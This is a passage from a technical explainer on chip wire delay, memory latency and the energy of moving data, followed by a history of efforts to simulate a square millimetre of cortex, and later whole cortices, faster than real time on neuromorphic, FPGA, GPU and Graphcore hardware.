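Designers get around the square by cutting a long wire into segments and placing a small amplifier, called a repeater, at the start of each one. If a repeater takes a time $g$ and each segment has length $l$, the whole trip takes

$$t = \frac{L}{l}\left(g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r c\, l^2\right)$$

With too few repeaters the segments are slow, and with too many the signal spends its time in the repeaters. The total is lowest when a segment takes exactly as long as its repeater, which Matzke describes as a rule of thumb at Texas Instruments. The delay is then $L\sqrt{2grc}$, which grows in proportion to the length. (This treats $g$ as fixed. In a real circuit it also depends on the size of the repeater and on the wire it drives.)

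*The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) estimates the delay of such a wire at about 55 picoseconds per millimetre in a 180-nanometre process and forecasts around 80 in a 35-nanometre one. Signals with these delays travel at 4 to 6% of the speed of light, roughly a tenth of the speed that *Brain Efficiency* assumes when it compares a chip with a brain.

Repeaters increase the energy each signal uses, because it has to charge their inputs as well as the wire. Ho and colleagues calculate that at the fastest spacing, one every 2.5 millimetres in the 180-nanometre process, the inputs add 60% to the capacitance of the wire. Smaller repeaters 4.25 millimetres apart add only 20%, which reduces the total capacitance by 30% but makes the signal take about 13% longer. Repeaters also take up silicon, and each one needs a connection from the top wiring layer down to the transistors and back.

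Repeaters improve throughput more than latency. On a bare wire, the next bit has to wait until the whole wire has settled, but with repeaters it can follow as soon as the first segment has settled. This lets long wires carry nearly ten times as much traffic. A step that needs one particular bit still has to wait for that bit to make the full trip.

### Why shrinking makes wires relatively slower

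Shrinking a wire's width and height by a factor of $S$ multiplies its resistance per millimetre by $S^2$. Its capacitance per millimetre barely changes, because its sides get smaller but the neighbouring wires move closer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, going from 250 to 35 nanometres raises the resistance of a top-level wire from 34 to 714 ohms per millimetre, but its capacitance only from 0.27 to 0.32 picofarads per millimetre. Over the same range, the delay of a basic gate driving four copies of itself falls from 90 to 12.6 picoseconds.

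Faster repeaters make up for part of the extra resistance. In their model, a signal takes 170 picoseconds to cross the best 5-millimetre repeated wire at 250 nanometres and 390 at 35. That is about as long as two gates take in the older process and 31 in the newer one. Ho and colleagues expected a milder rise, partly because they started from harsher assumptions about interference between neighbouring wires, but both papers end up near 80 picoseconds per millimetre.

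When a small block of circuitry shrinks, the wires inside it get shorter, and their delays fall roughly in proportion to those of the gates. A designer who shrinks an old chip and changes nothing else therefore has little trouble with wires. Wire delay becomes a problem when the designer fills the freed space with more circuits that must all exchange signals. Making the wires and the gaps between them four times as wide would cut the delay from 390 picoseconds to 210, but each wire would take up the space of four.

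### The Pentium 4's Drive stages

The Pentium 4 was the first well-known processor with pipeline stages dedicated to wire delay. Glaskowsky (2000), in *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed*, reported that two of its 20 stages, both labelled "Drive", only moved signals across the chip, and that he knew of no earlier pipeline with such stages. The chip measured 217 square millimetres, or about 15 millimetres along each side. At 55 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal needs 0.8 nanoseconds to travel that far, which is longer than the 0.67-nanosecond cycle at 1.5 GHz. The actual delay was probably longer still, because the 55-picosecond figure is for copper wires and the Pentium 4 used aluminium.

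A Drive stage doesn't reduce throughput while instructions keep flowing, but it adds to the delay when the processor guesses wrongly which way a program will branch. The processor then has to restart from the beginning of the pipeline, which takes 20 stages instead of the Pentium III's 10. Hinton, Sager and colleagues at Intel acknowledge this trade-off in *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, writing that a 50% higher clock rate might bring only 30% more performance.

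The designers kept the wires in the double-speed adders short by including only the circuits that frequent operations needed and putting the multiplier and shifter elsewhere on the chip. Each adder also worked on 16 bits at a time. The lower half of a sum was ready after half a main clock cycle, and the next addition could start on it while the upper half was still being computed. Ho and colleagues describe a similar compromise in Compaq's Alpha 21264, whose integer circuits were split into two clusters. A result took an extra cycle to pass from one cluster to the other.

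Long wires limit how soon a distant part of the chip can use a result. They do not cap the clock rate, because a designer can always give a slow signal more cycles to arrive.

### How much of a chip one cycle reaches

Agarwal and colleagues used their wire delays to forecast how much of a chip a signal could reach in one clock cycle in 2014. Wires on a chip run in two perpendicular directions, so the area within a wire distance $d$ of a point is a diamond of area $2d^2$. At 5 GHz and 78 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal travels 2.6 millimetres per cycle, and the diamond covers 13 square millimetres. The roadmap projected a chip of 937 square millimetres for that year, so the signal could reach 1.4% of it, which matches the figure they report. At 10 GHz the share drops below 0.4%. In the processes of the late 1990s, a signal could reach the whole chip within a cycle.

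A processor core that spreads over the whole chip gains little from extra transistors under these conditions. Its on-chip memories have to shrink or take more cycles to access. The paper concluded that conventional designs could improve by at most 12.5% a year, compared with 50 to 60% in the 1990s.

The paper's forecast of clock rates was more accurate than the industry's. The industry roadmap projected 13.5 GHz for 2014, which the paper called highly unlikely, while the paper's own cautious scenario projected 5 GHz. Desktop processors in 2014 ran at about 4 GHz. But heat was the main reason clock rates stalled, and the stall also kept the share of a chip that a signal could reach in one cycle from shrinking much further. Designers therefore never had to make a 10 GHz core work with less than half a percent of its chip within reach.

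Ho and colleagues predicted that chips would become collections of separate processors connected by a network, and that designing a chip would become more like designing a circuit board. They were proved right within five years, although Intel's immediate reason for moving to several cores was again heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor with an area of about 814 square millimetres, runs at 1.83 GHz, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). If its wires take 80 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal can reach about 11% of the chip's area in one clock cycle. The chip contains more than a hundred near-identical processors, each small enough to do most of its work within its own part of the chip.

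The 2000 forecast was least accurate about memory. It assumed that the typical time to reach main memory, 70 nanoseconds in 1997, would fall by 10% a year, to about 12 nanoseconds by 2014.

### A signal to main memory and back

Main memory is made of separate DRAM chips, which store each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Chips and Cheese's *Pushing AMD's Infinity Fabric to its Limits* reports that a lightly loaded desktop with an AMD Zen 4 processor took 82 to 83 nanoseconds to read from main memory. Memory has become vastly larger since 1997 and delivers far more data per second, but fetching a single item takes about as long as it did then.

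Processors hide most of this wait with caches, small memories on the chip that hold recently used data. The smallest cache sits next to the arithmetic circuits, and the larger ones are further away. The table gives the latency of several kinds of step and the resulting number a processor can do per second if each needs the result of the one before. The Pentium 4 figures come from Hinton and colleagues. The Zen 5 figure is indirect, because Chips and Cheese's *Running Gaming Workloads through AMD’s Zen 5* reports stalls of 11 to 12 cycles that the author suspects are waits for the second-level cache. For both AMD chips, the conversion between cycles and nanoseconds assumes 5 GHz.

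| Step | Cycles | Nanoseconds | Dependent steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Pentium 4 at 1.5 GHz | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 billion |
| Read from first-level cache (8 KB), same chip | 2 | 1.3 | 750 million |
| Read from second-level cache (256 KB), same chip | 7 | 4.7 | 210 million |
| Read from second-level cache, Zen 5 | about 12 | about 2.4 | about 420 million |
| Read from main memory, Zen 4 | about 410 | 82 | 12 million |

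The last row is the pointer chase, a standard test of memory latency. A program fills several gigabytes with records in random order, each of which holds the address of the next. The records don't fit in the caches, and the processor can't fetch the next record early because its address is in the one still being fetched. Each step therefore takes about 82 nanoseconds, or 410 clock cycles at 5 GHz, which limits the processor to about 12 million steps per second. Doubling the clock speed to 10 GHz would double the cycles per step to 820 but barely shorten the run. An 82-nanosecond step is still about 60,000 times shorter than the 5 milliseconds that Feldman's hundred-step argument allows a neuron, though this is far less than a factor of a million.

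Distance accounts for very little of the 82 nanoseconds. If the memory is 10 centimetres away and signals on the circuit board travel at half the speed of light, the round trip takes 1.3 nanoseconds. The memory in the Zen 4 machine is rated to take 36 cycles of a 2.8 GHz clock to open a row of cells and 36 more to read from it, or 26 nanoseconds in total. If another row is open, closing it takes a further 13. That leaves 40 to 55 nanoseconds for searching the caches, passing between the separate pieces of silicon that make up the processor, and getting through the memory controller. This breakdown is calculated from the rated timings, not measured. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a perfectly dense computer 10 centimetres square, limited only by the speed of light, would manage a few billion random reads a second, so present machines are slower than that limit by a factor of a hundred or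 more.

The same Zen 4 core that chases pointers so slowly can read a large array at about 50 gigabytes per second. The addresses in an array are consecutive, so the core can have many requests under way at once. A pointer chase fetches one 64-byte block per step, or 0.8 gigabytes per second, about a sixtieth of the array rate.

More cores can run more chases at once, but no chase finishes sooner, and some may finish later. Chips and Cheese found that latency rose quickly once other cores were requesting a lot of data, because requests began to queue. Intel's Arrow Lake chips have higher latency than AMD's when memory is lightly loaded, but Chips and Cheese measured an advantage for Intel once demand passed 60 gigabytes per second.

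### The energy of moving a bit

Changing the voltage on a wire once takes $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$ of energy, half of what it takes to switch from 0 to 1 and back. With a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and a supply of 1 volt, this is 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre. The energy grows at least in proportion to the distance, and often faster according to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), because a long route also needs additional circuits along the way.

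Arithmetic is cheap in comparison. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give approximate values for modern chips:

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 picojoules |

Fetching a 16-bit number from the other side of the chip therefore takes 9.6 picojoules, enough energy for 64 operations. Fetching one from DRAM takes 80 picojoules, enough for more than 500. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading from DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy per byte as reading from on-chip memory, such as a cache.

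Smaller transistors have widened the gap between the energy needed for arithmetic and the energy needed to move data. *Exstill* (2026) promotes its own chip, but its comparison of 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre technology uses published measurements by others. The energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and the energy used by small on-chip memories fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy to drive a wire of a given length fell by less than half, and a read from external memory over a conventional connection used as much energy as before.

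Delay and heat both depend on how far data has to travel. Moving twice as much data per second over the same distance doubles the heat from a machine's wires, even if the arithmetic used no energy. To run faster on the same power, the machine has to keep its data closer to where it is used.

### New metals and power from the back

Electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions. In a wire narrower than that, they also keep hitting the sides, which raises the copper's resistivity. In 2001, Ho, Mai and Horowitz allowed for a loss of around 10% from this effect, but in today's narrowest wires the resistivity is several times its normal value. Copper also needs a lining to stop it from spreading into the insulator, and the lining takes up space without conducting well. In a wire 12 nanometres wide, a lining of 2 nanometres on each side leaves only 8 nanometres for the copper.

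Ruthenium and molybdenum are the main candidates to replace copper. Both conduct worse than copper in bulk, but their electrons travel less far between collisions, so their resistance rises less in narrow wires. They can also work with a thinner lining or none. They help most in short, narrow connections, while the long wires at the top of the chip are wide enough that copper still conducts better. Even a metal that halved the resistance of a long wire would shorten its delay by only 29%, because the delay of a wire with repeaters is proportional to the square root of its resistance. For the same reason, cooling copper to 77 kelvin, which cuts its resistance almost tenfold according to Ho, Mai and Horowitz, would make such wires at most about three times faster.

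Moving a chip's power wires to the back makes room for wider signal wires. On a conventional chip, both lie in the same layers above the transistors. Intel's 18A process, in volume production since 2025, moves the power wires to the other side of the silicon, and TSMC has announced the same change for its A16 process. With this change, the supply voltage also drops less on the way to the transistors. As a hypothetical example, making a long signal wire 20% wider at the same height and capacitance would cut its resistance by a sixth. Its delay would fall by about 9%, because delay is proportional to the square root of resistance. But the manufacturer has to grind away most of the silicon under the transistors, which used to spread heat sideways from hot spots.

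### Stacked memory and logic

Stacking shortens wires much more. *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing* (Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues, 2015) proposed interleaving layers of memory and logic with dense vertical connections. It claimed that this, together with new kinds of transistor and memory, could make data-heavy programs 1,000 times more energy-efficient. The stacks on the market are more modest. The most common is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips next to the processor. Its current version, HBM3e, delivers five to eight terabytes per second to a large AI chip, while conventional graphics memory delivers about one.

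Vertical connections are attractive because they use little energy. In the energy model in *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an AI processor, passing a bit through one layer of the memory stack takes 0.148 picojoules, less than the 0.2 needed to move it one millimetre sideways inside a memory chip. HBM3e, a type of stacked memory, uses 3.44 picojoules per bit in total. In the paper's calculations, a much smaller stack could use 1.45, at 1.81 times the price per gigabyte.

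Stacking speeds up a pointer chase less. It shortens a trip that was only a small part of the 82 nanoseconds, and the 26 nanoseconds inside the memory remain. Even if a designer could remove all the other delay, the chase would run about three times faster.

Heat makes it hard to stack logic in the same way. Take a chip that produces 100 watts per square centimetre and fold it into $n$ layers with a cooler on top. Each side of the stack is $\sqrt{n}$ times shorter than before, so four layers halve the time a signal needs to cross, but four times as much heat now leaves through each square centimetre at the top. The layers underneath get hotter still. If each layer makes $q$ watts per square centimetre and the material between two layers has a thermal resistance $R$, the heat of the bottom layer crosses every gap on its way up, that of the next layer crosses one gap fewer, and so on. The bottom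 is therefore hotter than the top by

$$qR\,\bigl(1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, qR\, n(n-1)$$

The calculation is almost the same as for the bare wire, with heat in place of charge, and the result also grows roughly with the square of the length. The table's figures are based on a rough guess that each gap in a real stack consists of 10 micrometres of wiring and bonding material with a thermal conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree.

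| Layers | Time to cross the chip | Heat leaving the top (watts per square centimetre) | Bottom layer hotter than top by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 200 | 10 °C |
| 4 | 0.5 | 400 | 60 °C |
| 8 | 0.35 | 800 | 280 °C |

The industry's 2013 roadmap allowed 173 watts per square centimetre for 2022, and even two layers exceed that. For four layers to produce only as much heat as one, a designer would have to slow the clock to 63% of its original speed if the voltage can fall in proportion, and to a quarter if the voltage must stay the same.

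Cache is easier to stack because it makes much less heat than a processor core. AMD sells desktop processors with an extra layer of cache, including the Zen 4 chip in the memory test above. In that generation, AMD bonded the cache on top of the processor, which put more silicon between the cores and the cooler. AMD also gave those cores a lower maximum clock rate. In the Zen 5 desktop chips, AMD placed the extra cache underneath, so the cores are next to the cooler again.

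## One square millimetre of cortex: the attempt to simulate it faster than life

Simulating a piece of brain makes thousands of processors wait for one another thousands of times for each second of brain activity, whereas a pointer chase makes one processor wait for its memory. Since 2018, several research groups have competed to simulate the same square millimetre of cortex as fast as possible. Their first simulations ran much slower than life, and the fastest digital machine now runs the full model 22.7 times faster than life.

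### The microcircuit

The simulated model, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014, covers the network under one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and its connection data come from rats and cats. Each of its four layers has a population of excitatory neurons, whose spikes push other neurons towards firing, and a population of inhibitory neurons, whose spikes hold them back.

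Each model neuron is little more than a leaky capacitor. Its voltage $V$ drifts back to a resting value $E$ unless an input current $I$ pushes it away:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = (E - V) + R\,I$$

Here $R$ is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and $\tau$, 10 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and $V$ drops to a reset value. The spike reaches its targets after a delay and gives each of them a short burst of current. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reports average delays of 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory neurons and 0.75 milliseconds for inhibitory ones. The shortest delays are 0.1 milliseconds, the length of one simulation step.

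The neurons fire about 3.2 times a second on average, so about 25 of them fire in each step. Each spike crosses about 3,880 synapses, which makes nearly 100,000 synaptic events per step and about a billion per second.

*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes the microcircuit as the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. Larger networks are sparser, so they are easier to simulate for their size. When the model first came out, simulating one second of activity took several minutes.

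Neuroscientists want simulations that run much faster than real time because learning and development take hours or days. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race* that running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, because a researcher needs the result of one simulation to decide what to try next.

### One cycle of the simulation

The simulation repeats a cycle of four phases. In the *update* phase, each processor moves its own neurons forward in time and records which fired. In the *collocate* phase, it packs the IDs of those neurons into a list. In the *communicate* phase, the processors exchange their lists. In the *deliver* phase, each processor looks up which of its own neurons the spikes reach and adds the strength of each synapse to a buffer, in the slot for the time step when the spike is due to arrive.

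A spike in the model takes at least 0.1 milliseconds to affect another neuron, so the processors can simulate that much activity independently before they have to exchange spikes. Simulating one second of activity therefore takes 10,000 cycles of computation and exchange, one after another. If the minimum delay were 1 millisecond, it would take 1,000 cycles.

A program can skip few of these steps. The equation has an exact solution as long as the input doesn't change, so a program could jump over a quiet stretch of any length. But quiet stretches are rare, because a neuron with 3,880 incoming synapses receives about 12,400 spikes a second from the rest of the model, more than one per step. A processor also can't guess the missing spikes and correct small errors later, because the network is chaotic. A rounding error can make one neuron fire a step too early, which changes when many others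 fire. Longer steps don't work either, because the model's activity comes out right only with steps of about 0.1 milliseconds.

The time available for one cycle follows directly:

$$\text{wall time per cycle} = \frac{\text{minimum delay}}{\text{speed-up}}$$

Each cycle can take up to 100 microseconds when the simulation runs at biological speed. At ten times that speed, all four phases of the cycle have to fit into 10 microseconds.

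Adding processors shortens the update and deliver phases but lengthens the communicate phase. Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Real-time cortical simulations*, using a network of 20,480 neurons that exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond. Simulating ten seconds of activity took 31.5 seconds on 4 processes, 9.15 seconds on 32 and 237 seconds on 256. Communication took up 0.6% of the time with 4 processes and 92% with 256. Every process had to send a message to every other, so the number of messages grew with the square of the number of processes, though most were tiny.

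### From twenty times slower to twenty times faster

SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, has up to a million small, low-power processor cores and a network designed to carry spikes. Its designers aimed to run simulations in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) describes the first run of the full microcircuit on it, which needed shorter steps and therefore had to run more slowly. The simulation took 20 times as long as the activity it simulated.

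Rhodes and colleagues traced much of the slowdown to how the software divided the work. Each core updated its neurons and handled every incoming spike, including more than 300 extra messages per step for background input and long delays. The team gave these jobs to separate cores, which passed data through shared memory. Each step then took 20,000 clock cycles instead of 400,000, and in 2019 SpiNNaker reached real time.

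It kept to that schedule by discarding any spikes that a core had not processed in time. One core could handle about 26 spikes per step, and more arrived at peaks of activity. The runs lost between 0.8% and 3% of all synaptic events. Rhodes and colleagues compared the run that lost 0.8% with a reference simulation, and the statistics of the network's activity still matched.

Two years later, Kurth and colleagues caught up using ordinary processors, running the simulation at 1.5 times real time on one machine with 128 cores and 1.9 times on two such machines. Doubling the hardware made the simulation 26% faster and raised its energy use by 45%. The cores often had to wait for memory, and how the program spread its work over cores that shared a cache clearly affected the speed.

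*Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation that ran at about four times real time on an IBM machine built from several hundred FPGAs, chips whose logic circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The system recomputed the synapses from random numbers each time it needed them, rather than storing them. This avoids much memory traffic but rules out learning, because learning changes individual synapses.

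One graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, reached a speed-up of 3.7 in 2023 with all synapses stored. Its software starts four programs on the card in every step. According to Senk and colleagues, each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the speed-up could not exceed about 10 even if the computing took no time.

The largest jump came the same year from neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGA boards at RWTH Aachen University. According to *Building on models* (2025), the project grew out of a discussion with neuroscientists who needed faster-than-life simulations to study learning. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, report a speed-up of 20.4. They wired each board directly to every other board in its row and column, so that a spike reaches any board in at most two hops. Each board waits only for the boards it is wired to before it starts the next step.

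The table lists the main results. The energy figures, except the one in the last row, are from Senk and colleagues. The times per step follow from the formula.

| Year | Hardware | Speed-up | Time per step (microseconds) | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | Cluster of 12 ordinary machines | 0.4 | 250 | 9,900 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 | 100 | 600 |
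| 2021 | Two 128-core machines | 1.9 | 53 | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM FPGA machine | 4 | 25 | 280 |
| 2023 | One graphics card | 3.7 | 27 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20.4 | 4.9 | 48 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13 |

(Analogue chips run faster still, but so far only a reduced version of the model fits on them.)

Kauth and colleagues also measured what contributes to the time per step. A single board with almost nothing to compute needs 0.76 microseconds per step, and exchanging messages with a second board adds 0.79. With 77 neurons spread over all 35 boards, a step took 3.0 microseconds. The full model is a thousand times larger, and its steps took 4.9 microseconds. So about 60% of each step in the full model went on delays that remain even with almost no neurons to simulate.

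Very little of that delay comes from sending the message down the cable. By simple arithmetic, a signal covers a metre of cable in about 5 nanoseconds, and a 128-bit message takes about 21 nanoseconds to send at 6 gigabits a second. Most of the 0.79 microseconds is presumably spent in the circuits at either end that encode, check and decode the message.

### Four Graphcore processors

Graphcore, a British company, makes machine-learning processors called IPUs. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core can read any address in its own 624 kilobytes of memory in six clock cycles. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes running the microcircuit on four IPUs. That is about 13 neurons for each of the 5,888 cores, and the simulation never has to read from external memory.

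A neuron's 3,880 targets are scattered at random over these cores. If every core received every spike, most would look it up and find at most one synapse for it. To reduce this wasted effort, Schöfmann and colleagues arrange the cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. The about 4,800 neurons in each row form a source group, and the about 210 neurons in each column form a target group. Each column stores all synapses onto its neurons, and each of its 16 cores holds only the synapses from neurons in one row.

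After the update phase, the cores in a row merge the names of the neurons that fired into one list, which is 1.5 names long on average. The list then goes to the core in each column that holds the synapses from that row. This core looks up each name and adds the strengths of the matching synapses to its buffer. The 16 cores in a column each keep their own copy of the buffer so that they can all write at once, and they add the copies together at the end of the step.

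Each core runs six threads, or streams of instructions, and a thread delivers on average about 2.7 synaptic events per step with or without groups. Grouping reduces the number of names a thread has to look up. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the worst-placed thread has to go through about 4 names per step with 16 rows, compared with 10 without groups. But groups also make the load less even. The busiest thread delivers about 18 events per step, compared with 12 without groups, and all the others have to wait for it. More rows would shorten the lists of names further but make the imbalance worse, and 16 was the best compromise.

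Delivery still takes the most time, and updating the neurons, the only phase that involves neuroscience, takes the least. A core can update two neurons with one instruction because their data lie side by side in memory, but synaptic events go to scattered addresses, so the core has to handle them one at a time.

At a speed-up of 22.7, a step lasts 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,150 cycles of the processor's 1.85 GHz clock. The six threads on a core take turns, so each thread gets about 1,360 cycles. In that time it only has to update two or three neurons and deliver up to about 18 synaptic events.

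Schöfmann and colleagues also ran the model on eight processors. Each core then had half as many neurons and synapses, but the speed-up fell to 15.6 at best, and a step took 6.4 microseconds instead of 4.4. They attribute the loss to communication across more processors. One Graphcore machine holds four processors, so the spikes also had to travel between two machines. In Amdahl's formula, adding processors may not help, but it never slows the work down, because the serial part stays the same. Here the serial part includes communication, which grows with the number of processors.

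The model needed at least four processors to fit in memory. At 7 bytes per synapse, the connections alone take up 2.1 gigabytes, and each processor has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory. A chip with more memory might therefore run the model faster, even with fewer cores in total.

The Graphcore system simulates a day of the microcircuit's activity in about an hour, only 11% faster than neuroAIx did three years earlier. Its timed runs also left out copying spikes to another computer, while neuroAIx recorded every spike without slowing down. The practical advance is flexibility. Changing the neuron model on the Graphcore system means recompiling some code, which takes seconds, while an FPGA system often needs a new circuit layout.

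### Energy per synaptic event

The usual measure of efficiency is the energy used during a run divided by the number of synaptic events. The Graphcore processors used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of activity, in which the neurons fired about 223 million times. With 3,880 synapses per neuron, the run produced 864 billion synaptic events and used 13 nanojoules per event.

This is less than a third of neuroAIx's 48 nanojoules, but the comparison is biased towards the newer system because the Graphcore figure covers only the processors. The neuroAIx figure covers whole boards, including memory chips and other parts that drew more than half of the power. Kauth and colleagues cite an estimate of 19 to 760 femtojoules per event for the brain, so the Graphcore processors use between 17,000 and 690,000 times as much.

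From 2018 to 2026, the energy per event mostly fell as the speed rose, whereas raising the Pentium 4's clock rate increased its power use disproportionately. These machines got faster by spending less time waiting, not by raising their clock rates. A machine draws power even while it waits, so finishing sooner saves most of that idle energy. The neuroAIx boards draw almost as much power when idle as during a simulation, and idle SpiNNaker boards would have used about three quarters as much energy as they did when running one.

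### Heat or latency

The Graphcore run took about 40 seconds of wall-clock time, so the four processors drew about 290 watts in total, or 72 watts each. Schöfmann and colleagues give the energy and the speed-up but not the power. Assuming each chip is about as large as Nvidia's H100, the heat flux was around 9 watts per square centimetre. That is less than a tenth of Prescott's, so heat did not limit the speed.

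The goal in this field is a speed-up of 100, which leaves 1 microsecond per step, or 1,850 clock cycles at 1.85 GHz. If the energy per event stayed at 13 nanojoules, the processors would draw about 1,260 watts in total. Spread over four chips of that size, this is about 39 watts per square centimetre, which ordinary coolers can handle. For a patch of cortex this small, heat wouldn't be the main obstacle even at 100 times the speed of life. (A whole human brain has several hundred thousand times as many synapses, which changes the answer.)

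However, a microsecond is very little time for communication. Senk and colleagues put the latency of InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers, at 5 microseconds for older versions and 0.5 microseconds for modern ones. A message between neuroAIx boards takes 0.79 microseconds, and every step needs two rounds of messages. On SpiNNaker, each chip that a spike passes through adds 0.5 microseconds, so a spike could pass through only two chips before the one-microsecond step ended.

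Raising the clock rate would not be enough either. Suppose the Graphcore chips could give off as much heat per unit area as Prescott, nearly 12 times what they give off now. Under the cube law, their clock rate could then rise by a factor of about 2.3. Even if every link between the chips sped up by the same factor, the speed-up would reach only about 50.

Senk and colleagues think a speed-up of 100 is plausible for an FPGA system made with smaller transistors, given a suitable communication network. They extrapolate from ordinary processors and graphics cards, where speed has grown roughly with the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Their estimate seems optimistic, because the extra transistors help only if they can do useful work in parallel, and doubling the number of Graphcore processors made the simulation slower.

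The evidence is better that a single, large enough chip could do it. When Kauth and colleagues ran their 77-neuron version on one board, with no messages to other boards, the speed-up was 124. Signals would cross the chip quickly enough, since at 80 picoseconds per millimetre they cover about 12 metres of wire in a microsecond. But the chip would need room for all 300 million synapses, and in each step its cores would still have to deliver 100,000 synaptic events and wait for the slowest core to finish.

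### What the model leaves out

The microcircuit model treats each neuron as a single point with one voltage, leaving out the branching fibres that process signals on their way to a real neuron's cell body. The model's synapses never change, so the network can't learn. About half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from outside the patch, and the model replaces their signals with random spikes or, in several of the fastest runs, a constant current.

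The test for a correct simulation is also fairly lenient. Because the network is chaotic, two machines never produce the same spikes for long, so researchers compare statistics such as how often neurons fire, how irregularly they fire, and how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated. These statistics can be insensitive to detail. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same if every synapse gets the average strength for its type, and that a theory without individual neurons can predict some of the statistics. SpiNNaker passed with 0.8% of its synaptic events missing. The speed-up of 22.7 is therefore for a network that behaves like cortex on average and has no memories or skills that a small error could damage.

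More detail would make the simulation slower, but how much slower depends on the kind of detail. Neurons with complicated branches would mainly lengthen the update phase, which divides well among more cores, so eight processors might run such a model faster than four. Learning would lengthen the deliver phase, where the machines are already slow, because they would have to change synapses as well as read them. Senk and colleagues expect longer run times for models with learning even at this small size. Neither kind of detail would relax the time limit, since the shortest delay between two neurons would still be 0.1 milliseconds.

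## Whole cortices and human-sized networks on supercomputers

Supercomputers can now hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but the only human-sized run described below with a known speed was at least 65 times slower than life. Four Graphcore chips run a square millimetre of cortex about 23 times faster than life. If neurons exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds, one second of activity takes 10,000 cycles whether the network has 77,000 neurons or 86 billion. The extra neurons only add work that different processors can do at the same time, so a large enough supercomputer might in principle run a whole brain as fast as the Graphcore chips run their patch of cortex.

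### Four large simulations

In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, each a computer with its own processor and memory. The model has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Its neurons are much more detailed than the microcircuit's, which have a single voltage each. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He called this speed impressive because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than life, even when they are far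 smaller.

The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has far more neurons with far less detail. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Each neuron is a leaky capacitor with four types of synapse, and the GPUs exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond. One second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. (The undated documentation of the Digital Twin Brain, as the project also calls its model, gives a slowdown of 560 on 10,000 GPUs, presumably for a different version.)

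Researchers in Italy and at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany are preparing software for JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 GPUs, the model ran about 15 times slower than life. They also enlarged a randomly connected network in steps to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, using 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

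Anything larger in their paper is an estimate. For each estimate, four processes built their shares of a much bigger network as though the other processes existed. This shows how much memory the network would need and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast it would run, because no neurons fire. From such estimates, Golosio and colleagues conclude that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the team had demonstrated such a network running on JUPITER, but the paper supports only the claim that it should fit.

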